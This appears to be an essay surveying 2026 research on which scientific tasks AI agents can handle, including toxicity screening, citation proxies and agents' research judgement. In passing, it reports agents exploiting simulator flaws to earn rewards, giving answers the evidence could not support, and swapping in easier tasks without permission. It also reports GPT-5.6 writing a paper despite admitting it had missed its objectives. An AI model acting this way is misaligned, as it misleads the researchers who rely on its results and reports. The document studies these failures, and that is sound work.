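Nearly all the answers for the fly analysis are favourable, yet no agent completed it. One reason is that the questions apply to a single task, and the analysis is a chain of seven tasks. Another is that the agents had to build each program as well as run it. Established software already tracks flies well, so tracking suits a machine. Building a tracker from raw video was a different task, and it had no score because the agents had no labelled examples to test the tracker on. Favourable answers show that a team could build and measure a system for the job, but a general agent may still fail at its first attempt.

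AI has solved many open problems in mathematics, even though no training data can include their answers. The proof checker Lean makes up for this gap by rejecting invalid proofs. A biologist using AI to segment a thousand microscope images has no such check on each result, and so depends much more on the training images resembling the new ones.

A machine-learning paper involves both bounded and open-ended tasks. Agents are good at raising a model's score on a standard data set, which is a bounded task. Deciding whether the improvement teaches anyone anything is open-ended, and an automated reviewer that predicts conference decisions provides only a proxy for that judgement.

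Drug development is such a long process that a single row leaves out most of what matters. Some tasks within it, such as predicting how tightly a molecule binds to a protein, would get much more favorable answers than the whole process. Applying the questions to a small part of a project is therefore usually more informative.

### Is predicting toxicity a bounded task?

Suppose a drug company wants AI to predict whether a molecule is toxic. The output isn't fixed, because toxicity depends on the dose, the organ and the patient. The company could ask a narrower question, such as whether the molecule kills more than half of the human liver cells in a dish within 48 hours at a given concentration.

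The answer is now yes or no, and an instrument can count the surviving cells without an expert. Each test takes two days, but robots can run many side by side. Once the results are in, a computer can score any number of predictions against them almost instantly. The question can also stay the same for years. The data are adequate if the company has tested molecules similar to the ones it plans to design, including many that were toxic. With such data, predicting the result of the dish test is a bounded task.

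The next stage, however, requires knowing whether the molecule will harm patients. Cells in a dish have no immune system and aren't exposed to a drug every day for years. The body may also turn a harmless molecule into a harmful one. A model could predict the dish test perfectly and still miss these harms.

The company could try to train the model on harm to patients instead, but those labels are slow, expensive and unreliable. Suppose that half of the 320 patients in rentosertib's Phase 3 trial take the drug and that it injures the liver of one patient in every 1,000. The chance that the trial would see no such injury is:

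0.999^160 ≈ 0.85

A harmful drug would probably appear safe in the trial. The training data would also lack the most toxic molecules, because companies drop those before testing them in people.

Health records cover far more patients. But Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) caution in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that records of past treatment show correlations, not causes. If patients on a drug have more liver trouble, the disease it treats may be responsible, rather than the drug.

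The dish test can still serve as a filter. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 molecules would harm patients, and the model rejects 80 of these along with 90 of the 900 safe ones. Of the 830 molecules left, 20 are harmful, so the harmful share falls from 10% to 2.4%. But more than half of the 170 rejected molecules were safe, and one of them might have been the best drug. AI could take over the prediction, but the company would have to decide how many safe molecules it was willing to lose, and it would still need the trials.

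### What makes a task easier to automate

The answers for a task can change when someone builds what was missing. For protein structure prediction, laboratories built the archive of structures and CASP's organisers built the test, but someone also had to narrow the question. Biologists originally wanted to explain how a loose chain folds into its final shape. AlphaFold 2 predicts only the final shape. This let its designers use the huge supply of protein sequences, which contain much information about final shapes but little about how chains reach them.

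Battleday and Gershman credit AlphaFold 2's designers with narrowing the question to a protein's final shape, although CASP had long been testing predictions of that shape. Because of this narrower focus, the model doesn't describe the folding process, and it is less reliable at predicting the effects of a new mutation.

A useful data set may consist mostly of failed experiments. Journals seldom publish these, so a model trained on papers has few examples of recipes that didn't work. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which chemists trained a model on their own unpublished failed attempts to make crystals. The model was then better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds.

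A checker can help create training data as well as test answers. Mathematicians had written too few formal proofs to train a large model, so Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used a language model to translate ordinary mathematics problems into Lean. According to Kohli, the system then tried to prove or disprove millions of problems and learned from each proof that Lean accepted.

Simulators can play a similar role where experiments are slow. Bisht and colleagues want developers to train scientific AI on simulations of molecules and physical systems, which can produce as many failures as training requires. Tomašev and colleagues also value simulations but would use them to filter ideas rather than replace experiments, because agents are good at finding flaws in a simulation that let them earn a reward without solving the real problem.

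Even a judgement about research can become a bounded task if someone finds a proxy for it. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations as the proxy. They assembled about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had significantly more citations, and trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. On pairs from 2025, later than any in the training data, the best model was right 83% of the time, up from 72% before this training. An answer counted as right only if the model picked the more cited paper whichever order the two were shown in.

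Tong and colleagues then used one of these models as the judge while training another to propose research ideas. The trained model's proposals beat those of the untrained version in comparisons of potential impact. Training this way makes citations a target, which may make them a worse guide to good research. Papers on fashionable topics attract citations whether or not they are important, so a model rewarded for predicted citations could learn to propose fashionable topics.

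### When a system optimises the score

Searching among more candidates can make a good score misleading. Suppose a program generates a million molecules, of which 1,000 would make good drugs. A scoring model accepts all the good ones and only 1% of the rest. That 1% comes to 9,990 molecules, so about 91% of the accepted molecules are bad. Picking only the highest-scoring molecules may not help, because some of those scores will be large overestimates.

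The score may also measure only part of what people want. GNoME searched for stable crystals, but chemists who assessed its output asked whether the materials were new, useful and possible to make. The overwhelming majority failed at least one of these tests, according to Bisht and colleagues. They also report that other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted structures by the time of publication. Few people have tried to make the others, so 736 out of 2.2 million is not a success rate, but it does show that far more structures had been predicted than checked.

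Kohli reports that his collaborators now have to state problems extremely precisely when they use agents. Otherwise the agents tend to find solutions that break assumptions the scientists made but did not write down.

A benchmark can give an agent credit for the right answer even when the agent had no grounds for it. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) removed the evidence for the expected answers from a set of analysis tasks, and agents running Claude models still received 77% of the credit. The agents stated in only 35% of the runs that the data were insufficient to answer the question, and in 84% of those runs they gave the expected answer anyway.

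High scores can even help a wrong idea persist. In *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, Djajadikerta gives the example of William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in London in the mid-nineteenth century. Farr found that deaths fell with height above the Thames and blamed bad air that collected in low places. An AI trained on his records could have accurately predicted which districts would suffer most in the next outbreak. But low districts were also closer to the contaminated river, and nobody had recorded anything about microbes in the water. The model's accuracy would not have revealed that the cause was missing from the records.

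### Can agents learn scientific judgement?

The main objection to criteria like these is that they describe tools that need people to set up their work. A general agent with good judgement could pick its own question, notice when a score had become misleading and change course, so it would matter much less whether someone had defined the task in advance.

The best evidence for this view comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight AI research problems. The participants only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone, using one GPU for up to 40 hours. The study then compared how much GPU time each participant needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the model's multiplier was 2.

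Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3 against the best expert on each problem, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The leading models' multiplier has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, which ignore the time taken, have doubled about every 15 months.

This is strong evidence that agents can choose good experiments, which many people would have counted as judgement. But Jaffe and Sherburn tested that judgement under conditions that are favourable according to the six questions. Each problem had a fixed goal and a score after every submission, and they deliberately chose problems that were quick to check.

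The same applies to an experiment in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. AI agents worked on how a weaker AI model could supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between what the weak supervisor achieved alone and what the strong model achieved when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

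Anthropic tested how well Claude chooses the next step in a research session, and Claude's score rose from 51% to 64%. The test used 129 moments that Anthropic had selected because the researcher was about to take a detour, and another copy of Claude judged whether Claude's suggestion was better than the researcher's. The rise therefore shows progress, but it doesn't mean that Claude usually has better judgement than the researcher. Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another ability that AI lacks for a time and then acquires.

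Bisht and colleagues argue that larger models and better software around them won't be enough in the natural sciences. Researchers tend to choose problems that are easy to measure, and this bias carries over to AI. Published papers leave out failures and much of the practical knowledge of laboratories. Training on people's preferences pulls a model's answers towards the consensus, and most benchmarks test single predictions instead of long investigations guided by the results of physical experiments. Bisht and colleagues accept that autonomy is more feasible in mathematics, where checking is fast.

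To test whether AI models converge on the same ideas, researchers gave 12 models from four companies about 100 papers and asked for new hypotheses. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas by the researchers' measure. Ten hypotheses from ten different models amounted to only 3.6. The models seem to produce similar hypotheses, though the comparison doesn't show whether ten human specialists would have differed more.

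They also cite *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), which examined more than 25,000 agent runs in eight fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the recorded runs and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. The study used GPT-4o, GPT-OSS and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all well behind current models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the reasoning steps. Two researchers worked on both papers, so the papers are not independent.

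The models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the software around them accounted for 1.5%. Bisht and colleagues take this to mean that better software won't fix the problem. The finding can also support the optimists, because the models are improving quickly and a weakness that depends on the model may not last.

Software may also help with some of this reasoning. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an ordinary planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs. The agent completed the full cycle when a protocol made it record each belief and link every change to evidence. A complete record makes the reasoning easier to inspect but doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion.

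Newer models still have trouble when nobody supplies a score. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tests agents on open research problems and reports that the agents accept weak checks of their own work and replace the assigned task with an easier one without permission. In one case, GPT-5.6 acknowledged that it had not met its scientific objectives but wrote the paper anyway.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested whether agents can identify their own best ideas. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, read seven recent papers, proposed small follow-up experiments and ranked their proposals. Other agents then attempted every experiment, regardless of rank. AI auditors judged 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way.

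The agents' rankings added little. An agent's top-ranked experiment was the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would be, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the experiment the agent had written down first. For one paper, all eight runs with the four larger models began with the same check, which fits the concern that models think alike.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals, based on literature up to 2025, with papers published in 2026. The proposals matched the new papers' ideas only 18% as well as those papers matched one another. They shared research problems with the papers much more often than they shared methods.

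An idea that nobody pursued could still be a good one, so 11 reviewers assessed a sample without knowing the source. On a 100-point scale, the AI proposals scored 20 points lower than the human papers for expected success, but only 4 points lower for presentation. The proposals that matched no human paper did worst. However, most of the models were smaller than the leading ones, so the study is weak evidence about the best agents.

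These results conflict less than they seem, because TasteVal's agents could see how each attempt scored and adjust the next one, while Kanke's had to say what was worth trying before they had any results. So far, agents have shown good judgement in pursuing a fixed question but much less in choosing the question. Hassabis calls asking the right question the hardest part of science. He suggests training a model only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In early 2026, he said that current systems would clearly fail.

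If agents learn to choose questions well, it will matter less whether people can specify the question and the output in advance. Better judgement could also reduce the number of failed trials, but each trial would still take as long. Tomašev and colleagues note that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years. They expect the queue for laboratories to grow as ideas become easy to generate, unless someone pays for more laboratories.
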